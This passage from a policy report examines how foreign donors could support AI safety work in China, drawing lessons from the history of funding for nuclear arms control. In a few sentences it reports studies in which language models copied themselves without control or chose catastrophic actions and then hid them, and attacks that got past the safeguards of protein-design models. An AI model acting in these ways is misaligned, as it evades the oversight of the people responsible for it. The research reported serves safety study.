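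Whatever the reason, the center's move fits the definition of hollowing out better than anything in the grant table. Beijing's arms control community lost one of its few members who could publish freely in English for foreign readers, and Chinese officials now have to deal with him as a scholar based in Washington.

### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

MacArthur's decision in 2021 to stop funding nuclear work worldwide can't explain the end of its Chinese programmes either, because its last known nuclear grant to a Chinese institute was made thirteen years earlier. The decision affected China mainly by making MacArthur unlikely to return and by reducing the money available to the American groups that organise talks with Chinese experts.

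Alexandra Toma, a specialist in nuclear philanthropy, estimated in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) that private donors gave about $47 million a year to work on nuclear issues, roughly $15 million of it from MacArthur. The foundation planned a final round of $30 million over three years. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She expected Longview Philanthropy, a newer donor, to give around $10 million a year, which would leave a gap of about $5 million after 2023.

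American grantees blamed MacArthur, not a foreign government. John Tierney, who headed the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, told supporters that his organisation would lose $335,000 a year from a budget of around $1.2 million. A group that loses more than a quarter of its income will probably try to keep its staff before it pays for a workshop in Shanghai.

Toma's forecast concerned the whole field, but it helps explain why no other American foundation took over MacArthur's old role in China. Donors would have been scarce even if China had not changed its rules for foreign NGOs.

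### State money and trained officials

Chinese state funding could explain why the arms control programmes survived the loss of American grants. Huo and colleagues calculate that more than 85 percent of Ford's grants to China between 2002 and 2009 went to institutions linked to the state. Ford's support also increased the number of specialists who could help Beijing define its interests in negotiations, and government bodies then created their own arms control units.

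It is less clear how much the state spends on this work or whether it deliberately replaced foreign donors. The growth of official arms control units is indirect evidence at best. Ministries might also fund different research than foreign donors did. In 2005 MacArthur described Tsinghua's programme as one of the few in China that analysed arms control independently, and a unit inside the nuclear weapons industry is not a substitute for such a programme.

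Foreign money did not necessarily make Chinese scholars sympathetic to the United States. Yan Xuetong, a Ford Foundation grantee, became a well-known critic of American double standards. Huo and colleagues argue that American foundations gave Chinese scholars concepts and contacts, which the scholars used for their own purposes. If this is right, Chinese officials had less reason to treat every foreign grant as political subversion, and American donors less reason to expect influence in return.

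### Fewer talks between the two countries

Poor relations with Washington reduced the demand for arms control experts. The Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue that two American institutes had run since 2004 ended in 2019. The Chinese and American governments met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue. It cited American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

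Zhao had given a more general explanation three years before that meeting. He wrote that Chinese leaders could not be seen to start talks under American pressure and that nothing would happen while relations remained so confrontational. He also found much deeper scepticism about arms control among Chinese policy experts than among Americans. Many Chinese specialists doubted that inspections would catch a more technologically advanced country cheating, and feared that inspectors would spy.

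He attributed part of this scepticism to China's lack of experience in negotiating such agreements, and proposed long-term exchanges to build that experience. For example, Americans could invite Chinese experts to watch practice inspections like those used to train US inspectors. MacArthur, Ford and Hewlett had all once funded exchanges meant to build such experience. Their withdrawal may therefore have done lasting harm, even though it came before the law and most of the institutes survived.

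The difference in size between the arsenals is another obstacle, which training cannot remove. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's stockpile at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. China has long said that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate limits. President Trump said in November 2026 that China had asked the United States to cut 2,000 weapons in return for China stopping its build-up.

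Official talks may now resume. On 19 November 2026, after a meeting in Shenzhen, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi Jinping did not repeat the demand that deep cuts come first, though the joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, told the Associated Press that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks. Chinese officials preparing for such talks will need people who understand verification, and many of those people learned the subject in programmes that American foundations stopped funding more than a decade ago.

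## Who does AI safety work in China and who pays for it

Most AI safety research in China takes place in public universities, state-backed laboratories and companies, which have Chinese funding for it. Russian arms control institutes in the 1990s, by contrast, turned to American foundations because their own government had largely stopped funding them. Foreign donors pay for some meetings between Chinese and Western AI experts, but no reliable figure exists for how much foreign money reaches AI safety work in mainland China.

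| Institution | Status | Known money for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities | Public universities | State and donated funds; no figure for safety |
| Shanghai AI Lab, Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed laboratories | No figure for safety |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry | No figure for safety |
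| DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and others | Companies | Their own budgets; no figure for safety |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of existing institutions | No separate budget that outsiders can see |
| Concordia AI | "Social enterprise" in Beijing | Sources of income unclear |

### Universities and state-backed laboratories

Tsinghua University in Beijing, which once trained arms control specialists with American grants, is now central to Chinese work on AI safety. The computer scientist Andrew Yao leads its College of AI, and the policy scholar Xue Lan leads its Institute for AI International Governance. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, heads its Center for International Security and Strategy, which holds talks with American think tanks.

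In July 2026 Tsinghua University's College of AI launched a hub for safety research. The podcast host Nathan Labenz attended the launch and described it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026). Speakers said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, two centres that house AI safety researchers. They also hoped to send students abroad and bring in residents from other countries. It is unclear who pays for the hub. The college's *Social Donation* page invites gifts from organisations, companies and individuals, but names no donors or amounts.

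Other universities work on specific dangers. Researchers from Peking, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities worked with colleagues at Stanford and Princeton to test whether AI models that design proteins would produce harmful ones. They built the test from 429 known toxins and viral proteins, and their attacks got past the models' safeguards up to 70 percent of the time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Fudan University in Shanghai has a policy unit, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

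Shanghai AI Lab has done some of the most direct work on the risk of losing control of AI systems. In a 2025 study, its researchers put 21 language models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a spike in workload or a cut in their computing resources. More than half tended to copy themselves without control. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, also tests models. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

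Chinese AI safety research has grown quickly. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). In 2023 there were only a couple a month. Labenz estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. These counts don't measure quality, but a field that publishes this much must be paying many people's salaries.

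Those salaries come mostly from institutions with domestic funds, and researchers can compete for more funding. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* describes a funding round in the state's national science and technology programme for AI. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and the technology company Ant Group also offer 300,000 yuan (roughly $40,000) per project for research on artificial general intelligence, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026). Neither source is dedicated to safety, and it is unclear how much of the money from either goes to safety work.

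### Company teams

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments that carried no penalties. They promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and allow some outside oversight. An industry alliance that works closely with CAICT had drawn up the commitments, and CAICT then asked the companies to report by mid-March on their teams and testing methods, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

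The companies' record since then is mixed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek did not sign when CnAISDA reissued the commitments in July 2025. Three Chinese companies had also joined an international pledge, first made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, to publish the level of risk at which they would take action. None had published one by late 2025, and Labenz found no change in July 2026. His best guess was that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job and would find it presumptuous to publish their own. He also found that five of ten companies publish safety evaluations.

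A new department with "safety" in its name does not necessarily mean more safety research. In August 2026, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a top-level unit led by a former TikTok executive. Most of its listed tasks are collecting, cleaning and generating data for ByteDance's models, though it may well do serious safety work too.

### How CnAISDA arose

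CnAISDA is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States created in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to describe its history. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. In 2023 several of them signed international statements on these risks, and China took part in the Bletchley Park summit in England, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes.

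Some of these experts wanted a Chinese counterpart. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea, and in July the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and several websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

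The result, launched beside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, was a coalition that did not force the government to choose a winner. Its founding members were:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation.
- **State-backed laboratories:** BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **Government-affiliated think tanks:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry.

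CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. It used Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

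The network's standing therefore depends heavily on the people behind it. Yao, whose work Xi Jinping has publicly praised, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In 2024 he told a Shanghai conference that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. Xue advises the State Council and chaired the science ministry's advisory body that in 2021 called for AI to remain under human control. Fu, who knows how to present a technical concern as a diplomatic interest, does not appear on CnAISDA's website, but she announced in Paris and in a newspaper article that it was China's equivalent of a safety institute.

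She also wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but it is unclear which part of the government provided it. Singer and colleagues suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. They think the leadership backed CnAISDA mainly to have a place in international discussions. That may be enough for the experts' purposes as long as China wants such a place. Excellent connections did not protect the Russian advisers whom Putin removed from a Security Council body in 2022 after they called for a ceasefire.

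CnAISDA has since gained some visibility in China. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the country's main AI gathering, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It is not yet clear whether CnAISDA can change what Chinese companies do.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is the best-known body outside these institutions. Its founder, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan and is a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that began in Oxford. SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025) calls Concordia AI a "Beijing-based social enterprise". The term describes its purpose but not whether it is legally a company or a nonprofit, which matters to a foreign donor under the Overseas NGO Law.

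Concordia AI does work that would be split among several organisations in the United States. It publishes a newsletter and an annual report on AI safety in China, keeps the database of papers, and runs a website that compares 47 leading models from different countries on capability and safety. It helped Shanghai AI Lab publish a strategy for managing the risks of advanced models, and in 2025 it was the World AI Conference's official adviser on AI governance. In October 2026 a Concordia AI delegation briefed employees at OpenAI's headquarters, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026).

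There is no reliable public account of who funds Concordia AI. Possible sources include consulting, conferences, Chinese donors and foreign foundations. It has written reports with the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research programme, but a joint report is not evidence of a grant. This uncertainty matters because much of what foreigners know about Chinese AI safety comes from Concordia AI, and readers cannot judge whether a funder might influence its choice of subjects.

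Few other organisations do similar work. Labenz concluded that China lacks the kind of AI safety nonprofit common in the United States, where a few people with an unpopular idea can persuade one wealthy donor to support them for years. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, directed by Zeng Yi, functions as the city's safety institute, so it is hardly an outsider.

### What is known about foreign money

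A foreign donor can pay an organisation in mainland China or a Western organisation that works with Chinese experts. Almost all the evidence is about Western organisations. According to Yaqi Li's China Focus prize essay, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), the Berggruen Institute in the United States and the Minderoo Foundation in Australia fund the AI talks between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Both donors are private philanthropies. Li also names Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as a donor to unofficial US-China research cooperation, but gives no amounts or recipients.

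There is no reliable total for direct grants to organisations in mainland China. Three American funders of AI safety, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, publish lists of their grants, but the amount they have paid to mainland organisations, if any, has not been established. Even a complete list would leave out some of the support that Chinese researchers receive indirectly. If an American organiser uses a grant to fly a Beijing professor to London, the donor's list will show only the American organiser.

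The figures for domestic giving are no better. EconoTimes notes that broad donation statistics do not show how much money reaches independent researchers. MacArthur's old arms control grants in China are easy to trace by comparison. If a government or a rival newspaper today accused a Chinese AI safety group of depending on foreign money, outsiders would find it hard to confirm or refute the claim.

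### Exchanges between Chinese and Western experts

Tsinghua's center under Fu Ying and the Brookings Institution have held Track 2 talks on AI and national security since October 2019. By early 2026 they had met twelve times, with delegations totalling nearly 40 experts. Their most concrete product is a glossary of AI terms with parallel American and Chinese definitions, which they published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. The glossary matters because negotiators who mean different things by "loss of control" can agree on a text and still disagree about what it requires.

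The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, convenes them, and Yao is one of the main Chinese conveners. Five meetings have taken place since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. The Shanghai meeting, in July 2025, dealt with deception by AI systems. Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads, co-hosted it. It is unclear how the organisers divided the costs.

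Researchers also meet outside these series. In March 2026, staff from the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan to compare American and Chinese rules. Singapore has worked with BAAI on testing models for weaknesses. Its government also hosted a conference whose 2025 statement on research priorities had 88 signatories from 11 countries. BAAI is harder for American organisations to work with because it is on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations.

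Li argues that research contacts between the two countries grew after 2025 while cooperation between their governments collapsed. He gives three reasons: both countries face the same technical risks, no international scientific body exists to assess them, and the researchers know one another well. Private funding also helped, because it meant the talks didn't need government money or approval.

The essay shows convincingly that the contacts survived, but its evidence that they grew is weaker because it lists meetings and publications without counting them by year. Li has held research posts at Fudan, which hosted one of the meetings he cites. His explanation also doesn't fit arms control well. Experts on both sides faced a shared danger and had known one another for decades, but the unofficial US-China nuclear dialogue ended in 2019. Private funding protects a dialogue from a change of president,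 but the foundation can still decide to stop funding it, as MacArthur did with its nuclear grantees.

His forecast that no bilateral framework on AI might follow during Trump's presidency is already out of date. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, ending a two-year freeze, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that negotiators proposed a system in September for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. Chinese experts can now present work on accidents, cyberattacks or human control as support for official policy, which should make a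 meeting with Americans easier to justify to a university. Calling for slower AI development is riskier. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal to slow development as "fearmongering".

### Is there a gap for foreign donors to fill?

A Chinese AI researcher who loses a foreign grant will usually still have a job, unlike many of the Russian specialists who depended on foundations in the 1990s. But there might not be enough Chinese funding for research on extreme risks, such as losing control of AI systems, or for criticism from people who do not answer to the state or to an AI company.

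The evidence for a shortage of extreme-risk research comes mainly from official priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* says that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence in a comprehensive report, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. National guidelines for AI emergencies, issued in September 2025, cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks but not loss of control. CnAISDA, whose experts care most about catastrophic risks, had no visible budget of its own.

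However, Chinese institutions already do a lot of this research. Shanghai AI Lab has studied self-replication, and for a 2025 paper, researchers from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Tsinghua and elsewhere ran 14,400 simulations of high-stakes decisions with 12 language models. Many of the models chose catastrophic actions on their own and then tried to hide them. By September 2026 China's AI regulator was also warning about loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Any shortage is probably smaller than it was in 2023, and Chinese money could end it if the government's priorities keep moving in this direction.

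Independent criticism is harder to assess. Concordia AI publishes a comparison of models, in Chinese, that shows Chinese models have weaker safeguards than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 it also asked whether China could safely release its best models for anyone to download. Even company employees can criticise the industry to some extent. Staff of DeepSeek and Alibaba joined legal scholars in a 2025 article in *Science* that urged Chinese developers to be more open about their safety measures.

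All of these critics address companies or offer advice that fits stated government policy. Chinese groups that publicly oppose the government's own AI plans are much harder to find, as are researchers who could keep working after doing so. Most safety researchers have university careers to protect. When Labenz asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American forecast of an AI race between the US and China, the professor said it was "too political". Labenz agreed not to identify the people he met, so nobody can check how typical this answer was. If it is typical, independent critics lack more than money, and a foreign grant could make their position worse.

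## How foreign money could lawfully support AI safety work in China

An American foundation with no office in China can lawfully support AI safety work there, but mostly by funding public universities or activities outside the mainland. If it had $300,000 to spend over two years, it could give the money to a group in Beijing, pay for workshops at a Chinese university, fund joint research between a foreign and a Chinese university, or pay for fellowships and meetings abroad.

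| Route | Does the law permit it? | Who must agree | Time to allow | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to a Beijing group | Yes, if the group is a registered nonprofit and files the project; no, if it is a company | The group, its supervisory unit and, in practice, the police | About four months | The group's managers |
| Workshops at a university | Yes, after filing | The university's departments and leaders and, in practice, the police | About four months | The Chinese organiser |
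| Joint university research | Probably, under the academic exception | The Chinese university and the authorities over its foreign cooperation | Several months | The Chinese project leader |
| Fellowships and meetings abroad | Yes, for people who already live abroad; unclear for people who travel from the mainland | The traveller's employer | One to several months | The traveller, after returning home |

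The law sets only a few deadlines, so these times are rough estimates. Some of the legal interpretations are also untested. According to its *Temporary Activity FAQs*, ChinaFile was not aware in early 2019 of any foreign NGO that had appealed a police decision on a filing.

### A grant to a Beijing group

Whether a direct grant is lawful depends on the group's legal form. The foundation has no way to file a grant to a company, which rules out the many small nonprofits that have registered as businesses. It may also rule out Concordia AI, whose legal form is unclear. A Beijing police official told foreign NGOs in 2018 that individuals cannot be partners either, so the foundation could not pay a freelance researcher directly.

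An unregistered group would be an even worse choice. In March 2021 the Ministry of Civil Affairs prohibited all public and private bodies from supporting social organisations that break the registration rules, according to ICNL.

A registered nonprofit could be both the partner and the recipient. It could sign a two-year agreement with the foundation, but it would have to file for $150,000 of work in the first year and file again for the second. Each filing needs a name, a purpose, a place and dates. A yearly survey of Chinese safety research is easy to describe in those terms, but general support for rent and salaries is not, and it is unclear whether the police would accept a filing for it.

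If the group skips the filing, its managers risk a short detention. The known punishments under the law are few, and none involves AI. In January 2019 police in Shenzhen detained Cheung Kam Hung, the head of a Hong Kong nonprofit that works on LGBT rights and HIV, for three days, according to ChinaFile. He was on his way to Fujian province for work he had not filed. In April 2021 police in a Tibetan area of Sichuan warned an Australian nonprofit that gave money to students, nuns and monks, according to ChinaFile's *Police Issue Administrative Warning to Australian NGO, Global Times Reports* (2021). The cases show that police do act against small organisations, but they are weak evidence of how police would treat a machine-learning grant, because both groups worked on subjects or in places that Chinese officials consider sensitive.

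### Workshops at a Chinese university

The foundation could instead pay for a series of workshops on, for example, how AI developers should report accidents. Peking University's rules on work with overseas NGOs, adopted in November 2020, set out what the Chinese organiser of such a workshop has to do:

1. Get the approval of the organiser's own school or institute.
2. Get the approval of the social sciences department for a policy workshop, or the scientific research department for a technical one. A workshop that covers both needs both.
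3. Get the approval of the finance department, if the money goes into a university account.
4. Get the approval of the international cooperation department.
5. Get the signatures of the university leader responsible for the subject and the one responsible for foreign affairs.
6. Upload everything to the police website, wait for a preliminary check, take the originals to the police and obtain a receipt at least 15 days before the workshop.

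A policy workshop therefore needs about six approvals before the police see the file. The foundation must also have proof of its legal status notarised at home, authenticated by a Chinese embassy and translated. One foreign NGO told ChinaFile that preparing its documents took several weeks and cost over $1,000. ChinaFile also reported that the education foundation of Nankai University in Tianjin, which has worked with more than ten foreign NGOs on student aid, asked the local police for help because its partners lacked time for the paperwork.

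The Beijing police official said that missing the 15-day deadline is a common reason for refusal. As of early 2019, ChinaFile knew of no filing that the police had publicly rejected because of its subject. Filings more often stall because no suitable partner is willing, or because the partner's supervisors will not sign.

The Chinese organiser takes most of the risk. At Peking University, the organiser promises in writing that the event will not harm China's security or interests, and accepts full responsibility if it does. The university can discipline an organiser who breaks the rules and demand compensation for its losses. An American programme officer who misjudged the topic would also be at risk while in China. The police can expel foreigners who break the law, and can detain for up to 15 days those directly responsible for an NGO's political activity. Graver cases can lead to criminal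 prosecution. Unlike the organiser, the officer can avoid most of this risk by running the project from New York.

Filing reduces this risk but does not remove it. In November 2019 China's foreign ministry announced that Beijing police had punished Asia Catalyst, an American nonprofit, for an alleged violation in March 2018. This was the first punishment of a foreign NGO under the Overseas NGO Law that the authorities had publicly announced, according to ChinaFile's *Chinese Government Says it Has ‘Punished’ U.S. NGO* (2019). Yet The China Project's *First U.S. NGO accused of breaking the Overseas NGO Law* found in police ministry data that Asia Catalyst had successfully filed. It is unclear whether the filing covered the work that the police objected to.

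Peking University also lets its staff invite people from overseas NGOs to events without a filing. Chinese universities must organise and pay for the event, the two sides must not have signed a project agreement beforehand, and nobody may publish the results in the NGO's name. The organiser still needs the internal approvals and must notify the police ten days ahead. The foundation could send its experts on these terms, but it could not spend any of its $300,000 on the event.

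Workshops suit subjects such as common definitions or testing methods, which benefit from discussion among Chinese researchers, officials and foreign experts. They are a poor way to pay for long research projects.

### Research between a foreign and a Chinese university

The foundation could give the $300,000 to an American or British university that already works with a Chinese computer science department. Under the academic exception in Article 53, the two universities should not need to file with the police. ICNL's *FAQ* says the article implies this exemption but does not state it.

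Technical research fits the exception best. A project on detecting when a language model hides its intentions counts as engineering however narrowly an official reads the article. It can involve a state laboratory as well as a university, because the list includes engineering research institutes.

A policy project between two universities should qualify too, since universities count as schools. But much policy research involves think tanks, which do not clearly qualify, whether Chinese or foreign. A Chinese university can also refuse foreign money because of the research subject. South China Agricultural University's 2019 rules on foreign funds allow grants for normal academic exchange but prohibit any foreign money for research on sensitive questions or national security information. Administrators with a rule like this could approve foreign funding for a test for deceptive models but refuse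 it for a study of how the Chinese military should use AI.

The safest arrangement under the NGO law is for the foundation's money to stay at the foreign university while the Chinese university pays its own researchers, because the foundation then funds nobody on the mainland. It is less certain whether the foreign university could send part of the grant to its Chinese partner under a joint budget. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a cautious university would ask the education authorities first. *The Foreign NGOs Management Law* notes another doubtful case, a foreign university that runs a short course in China without a Chinese partner.

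Mark Sidel, an American law professor, thinks the exception has become nearly worthless. In *Securitizing Overseas Nonprofit Work in China* (2021), he writes that Chinese universities objected to the draft law because they wanted to keep their older channel through the education ministry, and that lawmakers added Article 53 as a compromise. From 2018, the police trained universities to bring their foreign work into the NGO system. By 2021, in his account, projects needed approval from both security and education officials, and most collaboration had stopped, except for some non-sensitive research.

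Sidel advises ICNL and knows the practice well, but he was writing during the pandemic, when little exchange was possible anyway. Peking University's rules still exempt academic partners in almost the same words as the law. Researchers from three Chinese universities have since worked with colleagues at Stanford and Princeton on a test of AI models that design proteins. Sidel's account is therefore a good reason to expect slow approvals, but a weaker reason to rule out technical work.

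The Chinese project leader is again the person most at risk. At South China Agricultural University, for example, the project leader is legally and financially responsible for how the foreign money is used. Sending data abroad is a separate problem. According to Morgan Lewis, Chinese regulators pay particular attention to sensitive personal information and "important data" that leave the country. A project would avoid much of this scrutiny if it tested publicly available models with invented questions rather than sending Chinese users' conversations to California.

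### Fellowships and meetings outside the mainland

For $300,000, the foundation could pay for four one-year fellowships abroad and two meetings in Singapore, at $50,000 each. The law applies to activities on the mainland, so a fellowship for a Chinese doctoral student who already lives in London is the clearest example of funding that falls outside it. If the student returned to Beijing and the foundation kept paying, it would be funding work on the mainland and would need a filing.

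Flying people out of the mainland is legally less certain, because some provincial police have applied the law to events abroad. ICNL thinks paying for even one Chinese person to attend such an event could count as a temporary activity. A foundation should ask the traveller's university to check with the local police, since those police will have authority over the traveller after the trip.

The traveller usually also needs their employer's permission. Sidel reported in 2021 that party, security and university officials regularly told academics to decline invitations, or refused them permission to travel. Senior Chinese scientists have since attended AI safety meetings in England and Italy, but a junior researcher may find it harder to get permission.

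Setting up an organisation abroad is cheap. In 2025 AI Governance Exchange, a two-person group, asked donors for about $5,000 to set up a nonprofit in Singapore, including $1,500 for a local director, and another $7,000 to $15,000 for a month's work there. The group chose Singapore because the Chinese government tightly controls nonprofits on the mainland, and it told donors it could do things there that Chinese organisations found too sensitive. This may appeal to donors, but a Chinese security official could read it as an admission that the group was there to get around Chinese controls, and the Chinese researchers at its meetings would then have to explain why they went.

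Fellowships and meetings abroad suit training and frank technical discussion. Their main drawback is that some fellows will stay abroad, so a programme meant to strengthen China's expert community could shrink it.

### Service contracts and regranting

Hiring a Beijing company instead of giving it a grant does not solve the problem, because Article 9 covers commissioning work as well as funding it. A foundation that ordered a custom study of Chinese AI companies from a consultancy would be commissioning work on the mainland without a filing, which a company cannot make. Buying something the company already sells to everyone, such as a newsletter subscription, is arguably different because the company is not working on the foundation's behalf, but that reading is also untested.

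Contracts also carry a risk of espionage charges. In April 2023 Chinese media publicised the case of a man surnamed Li, whose Shenzhen consultancy audited supply chains for foreign companies. An overseas NGO had hired the firm for similar checks and asked increasingly specific questions about Xinjiang. According to a security-education text reposted by an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Li realised that the NGO wanted evidence of forced labour but kept taking the work. State security officers punished him under the Counter-Espionage Law and ordered his company to make changes. The South China Morning Post also reported the case.

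In another case, China's state security ministry said it had punished a resident, also surnamed Li, who set up a consulting firm with support from an overseas agency. The firm collected policy information and data on the fishing industry, according to the South China Morning Post. Both accounts come from the authorities, and neither man's version is known. If officials can treat fishing data as a security matter, they could easily treat a paid survey of how many chips and safety staff each Chinese AI company has the same way.

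Regranting, or giving money to an intermediary that passes it on, can be lawful inside China. A university's education foundation, like the one at Nankai, can receive foreign money for a project, and the police learn from the filing who gave it. At Peking University, the education foundation and the usual departments must all approve any activity funded by donations the foundation manages.

If an intermediary abroad, such as an American regranting organisation, chose a recipient in Beijing, it would itself be an overseas NGO funding work on the mainland, so it would need a filing. The original foundation might also be liable for disguised funding if it had earmarked the money for that recipient. A foundation should turn down any arrangement that would fail if the police learned where the money came from.

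An American foundation must also consider limits at home. APCO Worldwide's *China's Foreign NGO Management Law* raises a possible problem under US anti-bribery law when money passes through a Chinese partner. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The United States Labels Nonprofits as Foreign Threats* describes growing government scrutiny of nonprofits' foreign ties.

### The argument from the Russian precedent

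A grant can be lawful when the foundation makes it and still harm the recipient later. Every American grant to the PIR Center in the 1990s was lawful. Someone who takes Russia as a warning might argue as follows:

1. Depending on foreign money exposes recipients to punishment by their own government.
2. Host states tighten their control of foreign money when relations with the donor's country worsen.
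3. The Chinese government will treat AI safety as a security subject.
4. Funders should therefore avoid building Chinese institutions that depend on them.

Russian officials punished people who did not depend on foreign money, which weakens the claim about dependence. The four advisers Putin removed in 2022 held posts at state institutions. Igor Sutyagin had a job at a state institute when the security service arrested him over his work for a British consultancy. The PIR Center, by contrast, relied heavily on American grants, but it came off the foreign-agent register and kept working.

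Dependence on foreign money and legal exposure are better treated as separate problems. An institute that gets most of its income from abroad may collapse when the money stops, but even a small payment or a single foreign contact can put a researcher in danger. Most Chinese AI safety researchers would survive the loss of a grant because they have salaries from a university, a state laboratory or a company, but independent groups would not. According to ICNL, China's grassroots nonprofits relied heavily on foreign money to grow, partly because they were often unregistered and worked on subjects that were not state priorities.

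State control is also less closely tied to bad relations than the argument implies. China's new National Security Commission told the police ministry to draft rules for foreign NGOs in 2014, well before American exchanges with China began to deteriorate in 2020. Shanghai began making registration easier for technology groups in January 2025, when Chinese and American officials were not holding talks on AI. Russia fits the claim better, especially in 2022. But if a government can tighten control while relations are good, a foundation cannot rely on a thaw such as the one in 2026 to protect its grantees, so this objection somewhat strengthens the argument's conclusion.

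China's official interest in AI safety is the best reason to doubt that officials will treat the subject as off limits to foreigners. The Communist Party's leadership has made supervising AI safety a goal, the national AI regulator has warned about losing control of AI, and CnAISDA exists partly to talk to foreigners. AI Governance Exchange made a similar case to donors, citing public statements by senior leaders and a Chinese standards body's framework that covers the risks of advanced models. A professor who organises a workshop on keeping humans in control of AI can now present it as support for government policy.

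Official interest in a subject does not stop security officials from getting involved, though. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the Chinese term for "AI safety" can also be read as "AI security". The Russian government's strong interest in nuclear arms control protected the PIR Center while its talks were useful, but it did not protect the four advisers once they called for a ceasefire. Chinese officials will probably welcome foreign involvement in some AI safety work, such as methods for testing published models, and object to it in other work, such as finding out what a leading company's unreleased models can do or how the military uses AI.

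Even if all three claims were true, they would not justify withholding all funding. Without foreign donors, Chinese state bodies and companies would still pay for most AI safety research, but they have less reason to pay for criticism of themselves or for regular contact with foreign researchers. The benefits of foreign funding can also outlast the funding itself. The PIR Center's textbook and school outlasted its American grants, and Chinese officials learned arms control in university programmes that American foundations had helped pay for. MacArthur's withdrawal from the nuclear field also did harm, though no Russian or Chinese law forced it.

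The argument does support a narrower rule that a foreign foundation should not become the main source of salaries for a mainland institute. With $300,000, a foundation could easily become the main source for a small group. The same amount would be marginal at Tsinghua or Shanghai AI Lab, where it would do the most good by paying for things Chinese budgets tend to leave out, such as a year abroad or a joint test with a foreign laboratory.

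### Five precautions, tested on Russia

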